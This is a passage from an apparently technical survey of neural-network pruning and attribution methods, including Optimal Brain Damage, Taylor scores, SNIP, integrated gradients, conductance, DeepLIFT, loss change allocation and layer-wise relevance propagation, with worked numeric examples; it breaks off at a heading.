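Researchers who prune networks usually want to protect the loss over a whole dataset rather than one logit on one image. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper from around 1990, defined a weight's "saliency" as the change in the training loss E when the weight is gone. They estimated it with a Taylor series, which predicts the effect of changing the weights by amounts Δw from the derivatives of the loss:

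ΔE = Σ_i g_i·Δw_i + ½ Σ_i H_ii·Δw_i² + ½ Σ_(i≠j) H_ij·Δw_i·Δw_j + smaller terms

Here g_i is the gradient for weight i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The first sum is the first-order estimate from above. Le Cun and colleagues dropped it because they pruned after training had converged, when the loss is at a minimum and every gradient, averaged over the training images, is zero. Weight times average gradient would therefore score every weight as zero, even though deleting some of them would greatly increase the loss.

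They also dropped the third sum, which covers interactions between weights deleted together, and the smaller terms. Setting Δw = −w in what remains gives the score

s_k = H_kk · w_k² / 2

Suppose training has minimized the loss 3·(w − 2)² + 0.1·(v − 5)², so that w = 2 and v = 5. Both gradients are zero. The second derivatives are 6 and 0.2, so the score is 6·4/2 = 12 for w and 0.2·25/2 = 2.5 for v. These are exactly the increases in loss from setting each weight to zero. Although v is larger, it is safer to delete because the loss is much flatter in its direction.

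Le Cun and colleagues tried the method on a handwritten-digit classifier with 2,578 free parameters. The sum of the scores predicted the actual rise in loss well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. With retraining, they could delete about 60% with almost no drop in performance. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss much more than deleting by score, and random deletion raised it too much to fit on the same plot.

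The weakness of *Optimal Brain Damage* is that it ignores interactions between weights by assuming that the Hessian is diagonal. Babak Hassibi and David Stork objected to this assumption in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, usually called *Optimal Brain Surgeon*. For example, if the loss is (w + v − 2)² and both weights are 1, *Optimal Brain Damage* gives w a score of 1, even though raising v to 2 after deleting w brings the loss back to zero. Hassibi and Stork's score, w_k²/(2·[H⁻¹]_kk), estimates how much the loss will rise if w_k is deleted and the other weights are adjusted to compensate. It requires the inverse of the Hessian, which for ResNet-18 would have over 100 trillion entries.

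Computing only the diagonal of the Hessian is feasible. Gonon and colleagues computed the *Optimal Brain Damage* score, which uses this diagonal, for all of ResNet-18's weights in 51 milliseconds on a single image, compared with 3.6 milliseconds for a forward pass. They list such scores as unaffected by rescaling in theory but not in practice.

### Taylor scores for channels

Deleting scattered weights seldom makes a network run faster on ordinary hardware, but deleting whole channels does. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, went back to the first-order term to score channels. For a channel with activations a_1, …, a_M at its M positions, the score on one image is

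T = | (1/M) Σ_m a_m · ∂E/∂a_m |

and they average T over images. Because they take the absolute value before averaging over images, the score stays informative at a minimum of the loss. A channel with products of +3 on one image and −3 on another has an average product of 0 but an average absolute product of 3. Within an image, however, positive and negative products at different positions can still cancel.

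To test the score, they adapted VGG16 to identify 200 species of birds, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn, and ranked the channels by the absolute change in loss. They then measured how well scores that need less computation reproduced this ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Score | VGG16 on birds, within layers | AlexNet on ImageNet, within layers |
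|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| *Optimal Brain Damage* | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Weight size | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The Taylor score has a large advantage in the networks that Molchanov and colleagues adapted to a new task, but almost none in AlexNet on the data it was originally trained on. Comparing channels from different layers is harder. On the bird network, the Taylor score's correlation across all layers was only 0.14. Dividing each layer's scores by the layer's overall size raised it to 0.73. *Optimal Brain Damage* reached 0.65 without that correction. On AlexNet, that method had the highest correlation across layers, at 0.72, followed by plain weight size at 0.67.

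The experiment also supports ignoring the sign of the change in loss. When the researchers pruned many channels using the true removal effects, starting with the smallest absolute changes kept accuracy higher than starting with the channels whose removal lowered the loss most. A channel with a large effect in either direction is risky to remove along with others.

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) revised the method by squaring the estimated change in loss instead of taking its absolute value. Its first-order scores agreed well with the true effects of removal, and they worked best when computed after batch normalisation.

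### Connection sensitivity

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed pruning a network before training it. They attach a switch c_j to each weight, so that the network uses c_j·w_j, with c_j = 1 for a weight that is present and 0 for one that is gone. Testing every switch would take one run per weight, so they use the derivative of the loss with respect to c_j at c_j = 1. By the chain rule, this derivative is w_j·∂E/∂w_j, which is weight times gradient again. The score is its share of the total:

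s_j = |w_j · ∂E/∂w_j| / Σ_k |w_k · ∂E/∂w_k|

With the logit instead of the loss, the absolute values of the six products in the small network add up to 19, so the weight from h1 to y gets 6/19, or 32%.

Lee and colleagues compute the scores on one batch of about 100 images, keep the highest-scoring connections and then train the remaining network. They report very sparse networks with nearly the same accuracy as the full ones. As attributions, however, these scores describe an untrained network with random weights. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) applies the same formula to trained classifiers, so its scores describe the finished network.

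In *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) explain a flaw in pruning in one step with this score. They prove that, at each ReLU neuron, the products for the incoming weights and bias term have the same sum as the products for the outgoing weights. For h1, the incoming products are 4, 4 and −2 (from the bias term), which add up to the outgoing 6. For h2, they are 1, −2 and −1, which add up to −2.

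A similar law holds for whole layers. The products for the second layer's weights are 6 and −2, and adding the output bias term of 1 gives the logit of 5. The products for the first layer's weights add up to 7, and adding the products for all three biases (−2, −1 and 1) gives 5 again. Each layer's sum is the whole logit, so adding scores from different layers counts the logit more than once.

If bias terms are negligible, the scores in every layer add up to the same total, so a layer with 100 times as many weights as another has an average score 100 times smaller. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights across the network can then empty the largest layer and cut the path from input to output. Tanaka and colleagues found that the absolute scores in *SNIP* also follow this pattern closely. To prevent the problem, they use positive scores and recompute them repeatedly during pruning.

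### Pruning scores in 2025 and 2026

First-order scores are still widely used. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) describes many methods that rely on them and says their main drawback is the computation and memory that gradients require.

The second-order approach has changed more. According to *MOONSHOT* (2026), its successors replace the Hessian with the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives. Berman and colleagues tested the product of |w| and the square root of the Fisher information, and found in 2026 that it beat |w| alone. With the Fisher substitution, the *Optimal Brain Damage* score is half the square of that product, so the two rank weights identically. The 2026 result is therefore fairly direct support for a formula more than 35 years old. *MOONSHOT* names Optimal Brain Compression, a descendant of *Optimal Brain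 Surgeon*, as the state of the art for pruning a trained ResNet in one step without retraining.

A Taylor series describes the loss near the current weights, so these scores should become less accurate as pruning proceeds. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) found that scores based on the Hessian lost a lot of accuracy when pruning removed most of a network in one step. Repeated rounds of pruning and retraining were more stable.

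### Finding the filters behind a mistake

Gradients can also help find the parts of a network that caused an error. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia et al., 2021) scores a classifier's filters for a single misclassified image in four steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every weight, using the image's true label, and take absolute values.
2. Average these values within each filter to get the filter's raw saliency, s_k.
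3. Repeat both steps on every image in a validation set, and find the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of each filter's raw saliency. The standardised score is (s_k − μ_k)/σ_k.
4. Rank the filters by this score, highest first.

The third step is included because filters in early layers tend to have large gradients on every image. Suppose an early filter has a raw saliency of 0.5 on the misclassified image, and its saliency usually has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its score is 1. A late filter with a raw saliency of 0.05, a usual mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 4, so it ranks higher even though its raw saliency is a tenth as large.

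Standardising also removes part of the rescaling problem. Rescaling a filter by 10 divides its gradients by 10 on every image, so its standardised score stays the same. But only some of the gradients in each filter of the next layer grow, which changes that filter's average and can change its score.

### Correcting the mistakes

Levin and colleagues tested the ranking on every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified. In the first experiment, they switched off the top-ranked filters for each image. Switching off up to 100 of them lowered the network's confidence in the wrong class by as much as 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters and no change for the lowest-ranked ones. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most images (12%), and switching off more corrected fewer.

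This doesn't establish that the filters caused the mistakes. In an appendix, Levin and colleagues report that removing the top-ranked filters also lowers the network's confidence on images it classifies correctly. The top-ranked filters may simply be the ones that matter most to an image's current classification, whether right or wrong. Also, only 12% of the mistakes were corrected.

The second experiment took one training step on a single misclassified image at a time, changing only selected filters. Updating the top 150, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as updating the whole network. Filters with unusually large gradients are bound to do well in this test, because a small gradient step lowers the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared gradients of the weights it changes.

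A better test is whether the step also helps other images. For each misclassified image, the researchers found the ten misclassified images in ImageNet-v2, a separately collected test set, with the most similar saliency scores. Updating the top-ranked filters on the first image corrected more of these neighbours than updating random or low-ranked filters. The neighbours often involved the same pair of classes. For example, the nearest neighbours of a Great Pyrenees misclassified as a kuvasz, another large white dog, included both other Great Pyrenees misclassified as kuvaszes and kuvaszes misclassified as Great Pyrenees. Absolute gradients would group these two kinds of mistake because they measure how strongly a weight affects the loss but not in which direction it should move.

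### The case against the standardisation

*Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (Wang and Sato, 2023) questions the third step. If each filter's saliency follows a normal distribution, ranking filters by standardised score is the same as ranking them by how improbable their saliency is. But if some filters have longer-tailed distributions, a score of 4 may be rare for one filter and fairly common for another.

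Their alternative estimates the probability from the tail itself. For each filter, they set a threshold T at the 90th percentile of its saliency over the validation set, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the amounts by which saliency exceeds T. If n of the N validation images are above the threshold, the probability of a saliency above s is about

P(S > s) ≈ (n/N) · (1 − G(s − T))

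where G is the fitted distribution. The filter with the smallest probability ranks first.

On ImageNet, the two rankings worked about equally well, although they selected different filters. The last of ResNet-50's five groups of layers contains 41% of its filters, but it supplied 73.6% of the top 25 under the original ranking and 50.8% under the new one. Wang and Sato then tried a much cruder rule, updating only the filters in the last group that had large gradients. This beat both rankings by 5–10% on every measure. Success at correcting ImageNet mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a ranking has found the faulty filters, since changing late filters works well anyway.

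For a harder case, they trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed in the street. A network that has seen only white digits on black should have poor filters in its early layers too. Here, updating only the last group did almost nothing. Updating the top 20 filters from the original ranking, 96% of which were in that group, lowered confidence in the wrong class by at most 2%, compared with 6% for the new ranking. The new ranking did better, but both effects are small.

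Wang and Sato suggest that late filters rank high because their gradients vary little, so the method divides by a small standard deviation. This can't fully explain the ranking, because standardisation gives every filter's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the validation set, however small its gradients were. Late filters can dominate the top ranks only if they reach extreme scores more often, either because their scores have longer tails or because misclassified images affect them more. Levin and colleagues had already observed this second effect, as the average scores for misclassified images were highest in the deeper layers. Some of the apparent bias towards late filters may therefore be a real property of the errors.

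### Later work on error gradients

*FairFLRep* (2025) looks for weights behind unfair misclassifications, such as errors that affect one demographic group more than another. It combines two scores for each weight: the gradient of the loss, and the weight's influence on the receiving neuron divided by the total influence of all weights into that neuron. The second score resembles the contribution shares of the previous section and adds information about how much the weight contributes on the current image.

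Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, ran the most complete check so far of whether error gradients show where to repair a network, though for groups of layers rather than filters. He divided a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 into seven groups, used gradients on misclassified images to choose three to retrain, and compared the result with all 35 possible sets of three. The gradient-based choice ranked 11th. A random choice would rank at least that high 31% of the time, and Pasichnyk withdrew an earlier claim that the method selects the right layers.

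The gradients were somewhat useful. Retraining combinations that included the top-ranked group removed 6.2 errors on average, while retraining those without it added 1.4. The bottom of the ranking was more informative, since retraining the groups with the smallest gradients gave the worst results, adding 13 to 20 errors.

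## Scores measured against a baseline input

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x a score of zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to show that gradients can miss an input's contribution where the function is saturated.

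Removing one part at a time can fail in the same way. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1. The output drops to 0 only when both inputs are set to zero.

Baseline methods avoid this problem by explaining the difference between the logit on the image and the logit on a reference input, often a black image. They divide this difference among the parts.

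### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between the baseline and the image. With F for the logit, x for the image and x′ for the baseline, pixel i gets

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. If the baseline is black, the input gradually brightens. For f, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in f.

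The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. On each small step along the line, the logit changes by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times the change in that pixel. Adding up these logit changes gives the total change. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′) and using more points if they don't.

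In the small network, a black baseline (0, 0) gives h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and a logit of 0. The image (1, 2) gives a logit of 5, so the change to explain is 5. On the line from the baseline to the image, the input is (α, 2α). The sum inside h1 is 4α − 1, so h1 is off for the first quarter of the line and on for the rest, while h2 is on throughout. The gradient for x1 is 1 while h1 is off and 5 afterwards, which averages 4. The gradient for x2 is −1 and then 1, which averages 0.5. The scores are 1 · 4 = 4 for x1 and 2 · 0.5 = 1 for x2, which add up to 5. Gradient times input, calculated at the image alone, gives 5 and 2, which add up to 7.

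### Conductance

Every route from a pixel to the logit passes through the hidden layer, so we can also ask how much of the integrated gradients passes through each hidden neuron. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call this amount the neuron's conductance. For a neuron h, it is

Cond_h = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα

The sum runs over all pixels. Leaving out the sum gives the part of one pixel's score that passes through h.

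| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Pixel's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| x2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Neuron's total | 6 | −1 | 5 |

Therefore h1 gets 6 and h2 gets −1. The conductances in any hidden layer add up to the change in the logit, just as the pixel scores do. The columns also show which neurons contribute to a given pixel's score. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, developed an efficient way to find the neurons that contribute to the scores in a whole region of a pixel map.

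Earlier, h2 had a contribution of −2. The black image already produces half of that, because the bias term inside h2 keeps its activation at 1. Going from the black image to the input image raises the activation from 1 to 2, and conductance includes only the effect of this rise. Subtracting a baseline is therefore one way to cancel bias terms.

A neuron that is off can also have a nonzero conductance. On the image (4, 2), h2 is 0, so its contribution is 0 and removing it doesn't change the logit. But on the black image h2 is 1 and lowers the logit by 1. Moving from the black image to (4, 2) turns h2 off, which raises the logit by 1, so its conductance is +1. Adding the 18 from h1 gives the full logit of 19.

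### Integrated gradients on a hidden layer

Computing conductance from its definition requires the gradient of each neuron with respect to every pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this so slow that they limited one experiment to 100 images. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) removed the need for those gradients in three steps.

1. On the straight line, pixel i moves at a constant rate, so x_i − x′_i equals dx_i/dα and can go inside the integral.
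2. The factor ∂F/∂h is the same for every pixel, so it can come out of the sum. This leaves Σ_i (∂h/∂x_i) · (dx_i/dα).
3. By the chain rule, that sum is dh/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the line.

The result is

Cond_h = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

The method that Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje call neuron integrated gradients applies the integrated gradients formula to hidden activations instead of pixels. As the pixels move along a straight path, the activations usually follow a curved one. A program only has to record each activation and its gradient at a series of points, multiply each gradient by the change in activation since the previous point, and add up the products.

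At the last hidden layer, ∂F/∂h is the outgoing weight, so conductance is that weight times the total change in activation. This gives 2 · (3 − 0) = 6 for h1 and −1 · (2 − 1) = −1 for h2.

### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues' influence measure averages the gradient over a distribution of inputs. If that distribution is uniform along the line from the baseline to the image, the measure averages ∂F/∂h without multiplying by the change in h. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this version internal influence. In the small network, it is 2 for h1 and −1 for h2 on every image. Rescaling h1 by 10, as before, reduces its internal influence to 0.2 but leaves its conductance at 6.

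Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If a unit's activation falls from 0 to −1 and the output equals the activation, the output falls by 1, but the unit's influence is +1. ReLU activations are never negative, but they can fall below their baseline values. On the image (4, 2), h2 has an influence of −1 and a conductance of +1.

Leino and colleagues reply that they are measuring sensitivity, and they see no reason why sensitivities should add up to a change in the logit. They derive their measure from other requirements, such as that an input's influence in a linear model must equal its coefficient, and that a score may depend only on how the network behaves on inputs in the chosen distribution. I think both sides are right. An influence of −1 correctly predicts that raising h2 would lower the logit, but it is not h2's share of the logit's change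 from black.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's 2017 paper, needs only two forward passes, one on the baseline and one on the image, and a single backward pass. Where backpropagation multiplies by the slope of a ReLU, DeepLIFT multiplies by the ratio of the changes between baseline and image:

multiplier = (change in activation) / (change in weighted sum)

For h1, the weighted sum rises from −1 to 3 and the activation from 0 to 3, so the multiplier is 3/4. For h2, both rise by 1, so the multiplier is 1. Following the paths back to the pixels gives x1 a multiplier of 2 · (3/4) · 2 + (−1) · 1 · (−1) = 4 and x2 a multiplier of 2 · (3/4) · 1 + (−1) · 1 · 1 = 0.5. Multiplying these by the changes in the pixels, 1 and 2, gives scores of 4 and 1, the same as integrated gradients. The hidden neurons also get the same scores as before, 6 and −1.

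The two methods agree here because the sums inside h1 and h2 change at a constant rate along the line. A ReLU that is on for three-quarters of the line has an average slope of 3/4, which is exactly its multiplier. In a deeper network, integrated gradients averages the product of several slopes, while DeepLIFT multiplies separate averages, and these can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that shows this. For pixels that are never negative, the pair simplifies to

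f = ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2)
g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2)

The two functions are equal for all such pixels. On the image (3, 1) with a black baseline, both rise from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for f, but 2 and −1 for g. The sum inside the outer ReLU of g starts at 0 and ends at 1, so DeepLIFT gives that ReLU a multiplier of 1. But the sum dips below zero in between, and the ReLU is off for half of the line from the baseline to the image. DeepLIFT's scores don't reflect this because it compares only the two ends.

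In practice the two methods often give similar scores. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between them on several image classifiers. They advise against using this form of DeepLIFT in networks that multiply activations together, because its scores may not add up to the change in the output.

The rule above, called Rescale, is one of DeepLIFT's two rules for nonlinearities. The other, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative parts of a weighted sum separately. It is meant for functions like min(x1, x2), which a network can compute as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). With a zero baseline, x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, Rescale and integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to x2. RevealCancel attributes 0.5 to each input, because it averages each part's effect with and without the other. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to attribute everything to x2, while Sundararajan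 and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

### Tests on Inception and MNIST

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network trained on ImageNet, treating each filter as one unit. For each of 100 validation images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched them off one at a time and measured the drop in the logit of the predicted class. They repeated this with three other scores. The correlation between a filter's score and the drop in the logit was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.07 for activation alone.

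They consider the top result an artefact because removing one filter at a time resembles computing a gradient. But activation times gradient is meant to predict the effect of removing a filter, whereas conductance measures a filter's change from its value on the black image, and that value need not be zero.

Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after an average of 3.7 of its 5,484 filters. Only three of the 100 images required removing more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction on five images.

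The other experiment tested whether filters with high scores for a class can identify that class. The researchers used four sets of five ImageNet classes, with about 30 images per class for choosing filters and training a simple linear classifier, and about 20 for testing it. The classifier received only the chosen filters.

| Score used to choose filters | Accuracy with 5 filters | With 10 | With 20 |
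|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Activation × gradient | 57% | 76% | 84% |
| Internal influence | 49% | 62% | 73% |
| Activation | 47% | 49% | 60% |

Conductance clearly leads with five filters, but with 20, its lead over activation times gradient is only 3 points, which could be due to chance given so few test images. The experiment measures how well filters distinguish classes, which may differ from how much the original network relies on them.

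Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje ran a removal test that suits baseline methods better. On an MNIST classifier, they took the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from their values on the black image, reset them to those values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was about 255 for conductance, for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and for a single gradient times the change in activation. It was 146 for DeepLIFT's default setting, which uses RevealCancel in the fully connected layers. In the first layer, the gap was much smaller, with an error of 422 for the default setting and 454 to 459 for the other three methods. A single gradient did as well as conductance, which averages gradients along the whole line from the black image to the input, so saturation was probably not much of a problem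 in this network. Conductance took 564 seconds with ten points per image, and DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds.

### Choosing a vision-language model

Researchers also use conductance to compare whole blocks of layers. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance*, use it to choose among 48 vision-language models, which classify images by matching them to text. The aim is to use a few unlabelled images to predict which models will do best on a new dataset.

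Without labels there is no class logit to explain, so Yang and colleagues explain the length of the vector the model produces for an image. They average the absolute conductances in each block, which gives each dataset a profile of the blocks that matter most in a given model. To predict a model's rank on the new dataset, they average its known ranks on 20 other datasets, giving more weight to those with similar profiles.

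With one image from the new dataset and 25 from each of the others, the method scored 0.707 on NDCG@5, which measures how well the predicted top five models match the true top five. SWAB, an earlier method that compares datasets through text, scored 0.616, and a plain average of the known ranks scored 0.524. The profiles are therefore useful, but Yang and colleagues didn't test profiles built from a simpler quantity such as average activation, so the gain may not depend on conductance. In a separate check on five models, the distance between two datasets' profiles had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.13 with the difference in the model's accuracy on the two datasets.

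### Which baseline?

The main objection to all these methods is that the scores depend on a baseline the user has to choose. In the small network, changing the baseline from black to a uniform grey completely changes the scores for the image (1, 2).

| Baseline | Logit on baseline | Score of h1 | Score of h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Dark grey (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
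| Light grey (2, 2) | 10 | −4 | −1 | −5 |

The neuron h1 has a positive score for the class when the baseline is black and a negative score when the baseline is light grey. Both scores are correct, because h1 is 3 on the image itself, 0 on the black baseline and 5 on the light grey one.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a logit or probability near zero and has no visible content, and consider black a natural choice for object recognition. But Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline because the two don't differ, even when the pixel is part of the object, as in a photograph of a blackbird. Hidden neurons can have the same problem. On any image with x1 = x2, h2 has an activation of 1, the same as on the black baseline, so its conductance is zero even though it lowers the logit by 1.

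One reply is that the dependence on a baseline is useful, because an explicit baseline makes clear which question the scores answer (*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, 2026). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje note that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros, so leaving the choice unstated doesn't avoid it. I find this convincing, but it means that a neuron's score is incomplete without its baseline.

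Another option is to average the scores over several baselines, such as black and white images or a sample of training images. With the black and light grey baselines above, h1 averages 1 and h2 averages −1. These add up to zero because the image's logit of 5 is halfway between the two baseline logits. The averaged scores therefore describe how the image differs from a typical baseline rather than from a single one. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) aims to get the benefit of many baselines with less computation by linking baseline sampling to a weighting of the points on a single path.

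For medical images, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a counterfactual baseline, a version of the same scan with the signs of disease removed. It proves that if the baseline differs from the scan only in the pixels that cause the prediction, only those pixels get nonzero scores. The proof is almost immediate, since unchanged pixels always score zero. Producing such a baseline is harder because it requires knowing what to remove.

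### Which path?

A straight line is only one of many paths from the baseline to the image. Changing x1 first and then x2 takes the logit from 0 to 3 to 5, so x1 scores 3 and x2 scores 2. Changing x2 first takes it from 0 to 0 to 5, so x1 scores 5 and x2 scores 0. The scores satisfy completeness on every path, so completeness can't be used to choose the best one. The scores of h1 and h2 are 6 and −1 on every path, because the logit is linear in the last hidden layer. The scores of neurons in earlier layers can depend on the path.

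Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path because it treats symmetric inputs equally. They also argue that path methods are the only methods that satisfy a short list of desirable properties, including completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this second claim is false as stated. The claim relies on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes more demand never lowers the total cost, but a brighter pixel can lower a logit. They repair the claim by also requiring that no input get a negative score if the function never decreases.

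A more practical concern is that the line from baseline to input passes through images unlike any in the training data. Sarpong and Commey point out that training doesn't constrain the gradients there, and a realistic baseline doesn't guarantee realistic images in between. Several methods bend the path for this reason or to reduce noise. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces an image's coarse structure before its fine detail. It reports cleaner pixel maps than other path methods, but cleaner maps, though easier to read, aren't necessarily more faithful.

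### Loss change allocation

The same integral can score weights if the path runs through the network's parameters instead of its inputs. Training already supplies such a path, from the initial weights to the final ones. In loss change allocation, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the change in training loss among the parameters. At training step t, parameter θ_i gets approximately

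A_(t,i) = (∂L/∂θ_i) · (θ_i after the step − θ_i before the step)

where L is the loss on the whole training set. A negative score means that the parameter's movement lowered the loss. Over all parameters and steps, the scores add up to the total change in loss.

For the loss 3·(w − 2)² + 0.1·(v − 5)² from the previous section, training from w = v = 0 to the minimum lowers the loss by 14.5. The weight w gets a score of −12 and v gets −2.5, although both gradients are zero at the minimum. These are the *Optimal Brain Damage* scores with the sign reversed, because training starts from zero in this example.

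A real loss function curves too much for one gradient per step to be accurate. Lan and colleagues therefore combine gradients from the start, middle and end of each step, and divide the step further until the error is below 0.001. This takes a lot of computation because every gradient covers the whole training set, so they used small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Training was surprisingly noisy. On average, only 50% to 58% of the parameters that affected the loss at a given step lowered it. No fixed group of parameters produced most of the decrease in loss, and most parameters alternated between lowering and raising the loss. In a ResNet on CIFAR-10, weights reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

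In ten training runs of that ResNet with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers, each taken as a whole, consistently raised the loss overall. Freezing the last layer at its random initial weights lowered the final training loss, even though the other layers then contributed less. Freezing the first layer did not lower it.

Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates lagged too far behind changes in the other layers. Momentum, which makes each update depend partly on earlier gradients, delays a layer's response by about nine steps at the usual setting. When they shortened this delay for the last layer alone, its score improved almost in proportion to the reduction, and the layer began to lower the loss. The neighbouring layers did worse, as expected if their updates now lagged instead. The researchers also found that layers tended to make their largest improvements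 at the same steps, far more often than when each layer's record was randomly shifted by a step or two.

Loss change allocation improves on adding up the sizes of a weight's updates, because it assigns zero to movement that doesn't affect the loss. But it measures how a weight's movement changed the loss during training, and a weight can be essential without having moved. For example, a frozen last layer scores zero, even though it computes every logit.

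## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach, Alexander Binder and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the logit rather than its change from a baseline. It assigns the whole logit to the output neuron as relevance, then works backwards, splitting each neuron's relevance among its inputs.

### The backward pass

The simplest rule, LRP-0, splits relevance in proportion to contributions. Let z_ij be the contribution of neuron i to the weighted sum of neuron j (activation times weight), and let z_j be the whole sum, including the bias term. If neuron j has relevance R_j, the connection from i to j gets

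R_(i→j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the relevance passed back to it through its outgoing connections. The bias term counts as one more input. A neuron that is off contributes nothing, so its relevance is zero. In a max-pooling block, the largest activation gets all of the block's relevance.

On the image (1, 2), the logit is 5, made up of 6 from h1, −2 from h2 and 1 from the bias term, so these are their relevances. The sum inside h1 is 3, made up of 2 from x1, 2 from x2 and −1 from the bias term. The relevance of h1 is twice that sum, so the three parts get 4, 4 and −2. The sum inside h2 is 2, made up of −1 from x1, 2 from x2 and 1 from the bias term. The relevance of h2 is the negative of that sum, so the three parts get 1, −2 and −1. The relevances are therefore 5 for x1, 2 for x2 and −2 for the three bias terms together, which add up to the logit.

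Each connection's score is also a score for its weight. In a convolutional layer, where many connections share one weight, the weight's score is the sum of those connections' scores.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

For all six weights in the small network, the LRP-0 score equals the weight times its gradient. This holds in every ReLU network. If a_i is the activation of neuron i and g_i is the gradient of the logit with respect to a_i, then the relevance R_i = a_i · g_i for every neuron. The proof works backwards from the output.

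1. At the output, the relevance is y and the gradient of y with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose it holds for neuron j, so that R_j = a_j · g_j. If j is on, its activation equals its weighted sum, a_j = z_j. The z_j in the rule then cancels, and the connection from i to j gets z_ij · g_j = w_ij · a_i · g_j.
3. The slope of the ReLU is 1, so g_j is also the gradient at the weighted sum, and a_i · g_j is the gradient for the weight w_ij. The connection's score is therefore weight times gradient.
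4. If j is off, its relevance and the gradient through it are both zero, so the connection's score and weight times gradient are both zero too.
5. Adding up the scores of all connections leaving i gives a_i times the sum of w_ij times the gradient at each receiving weighted sum. By the chain rule, that sum is g_i, so the claim holds for i.

The argument still holds with max-pooling, because the gradient also goes only to the largest activation. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves the result for networks of ReLU and max-pooling units. The proof doesn't extend to smooth nonlinearities such as GELU, because the cancellation in step 2 requires an activation equal to the weighted sum times the slope.

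In a ReLU network, LRP-0 therefore gives the same scores as weight times gradient, which ordinary backpropagation can compute. Only LRP's other rules can justify treating it as a separate method.

### The other rules

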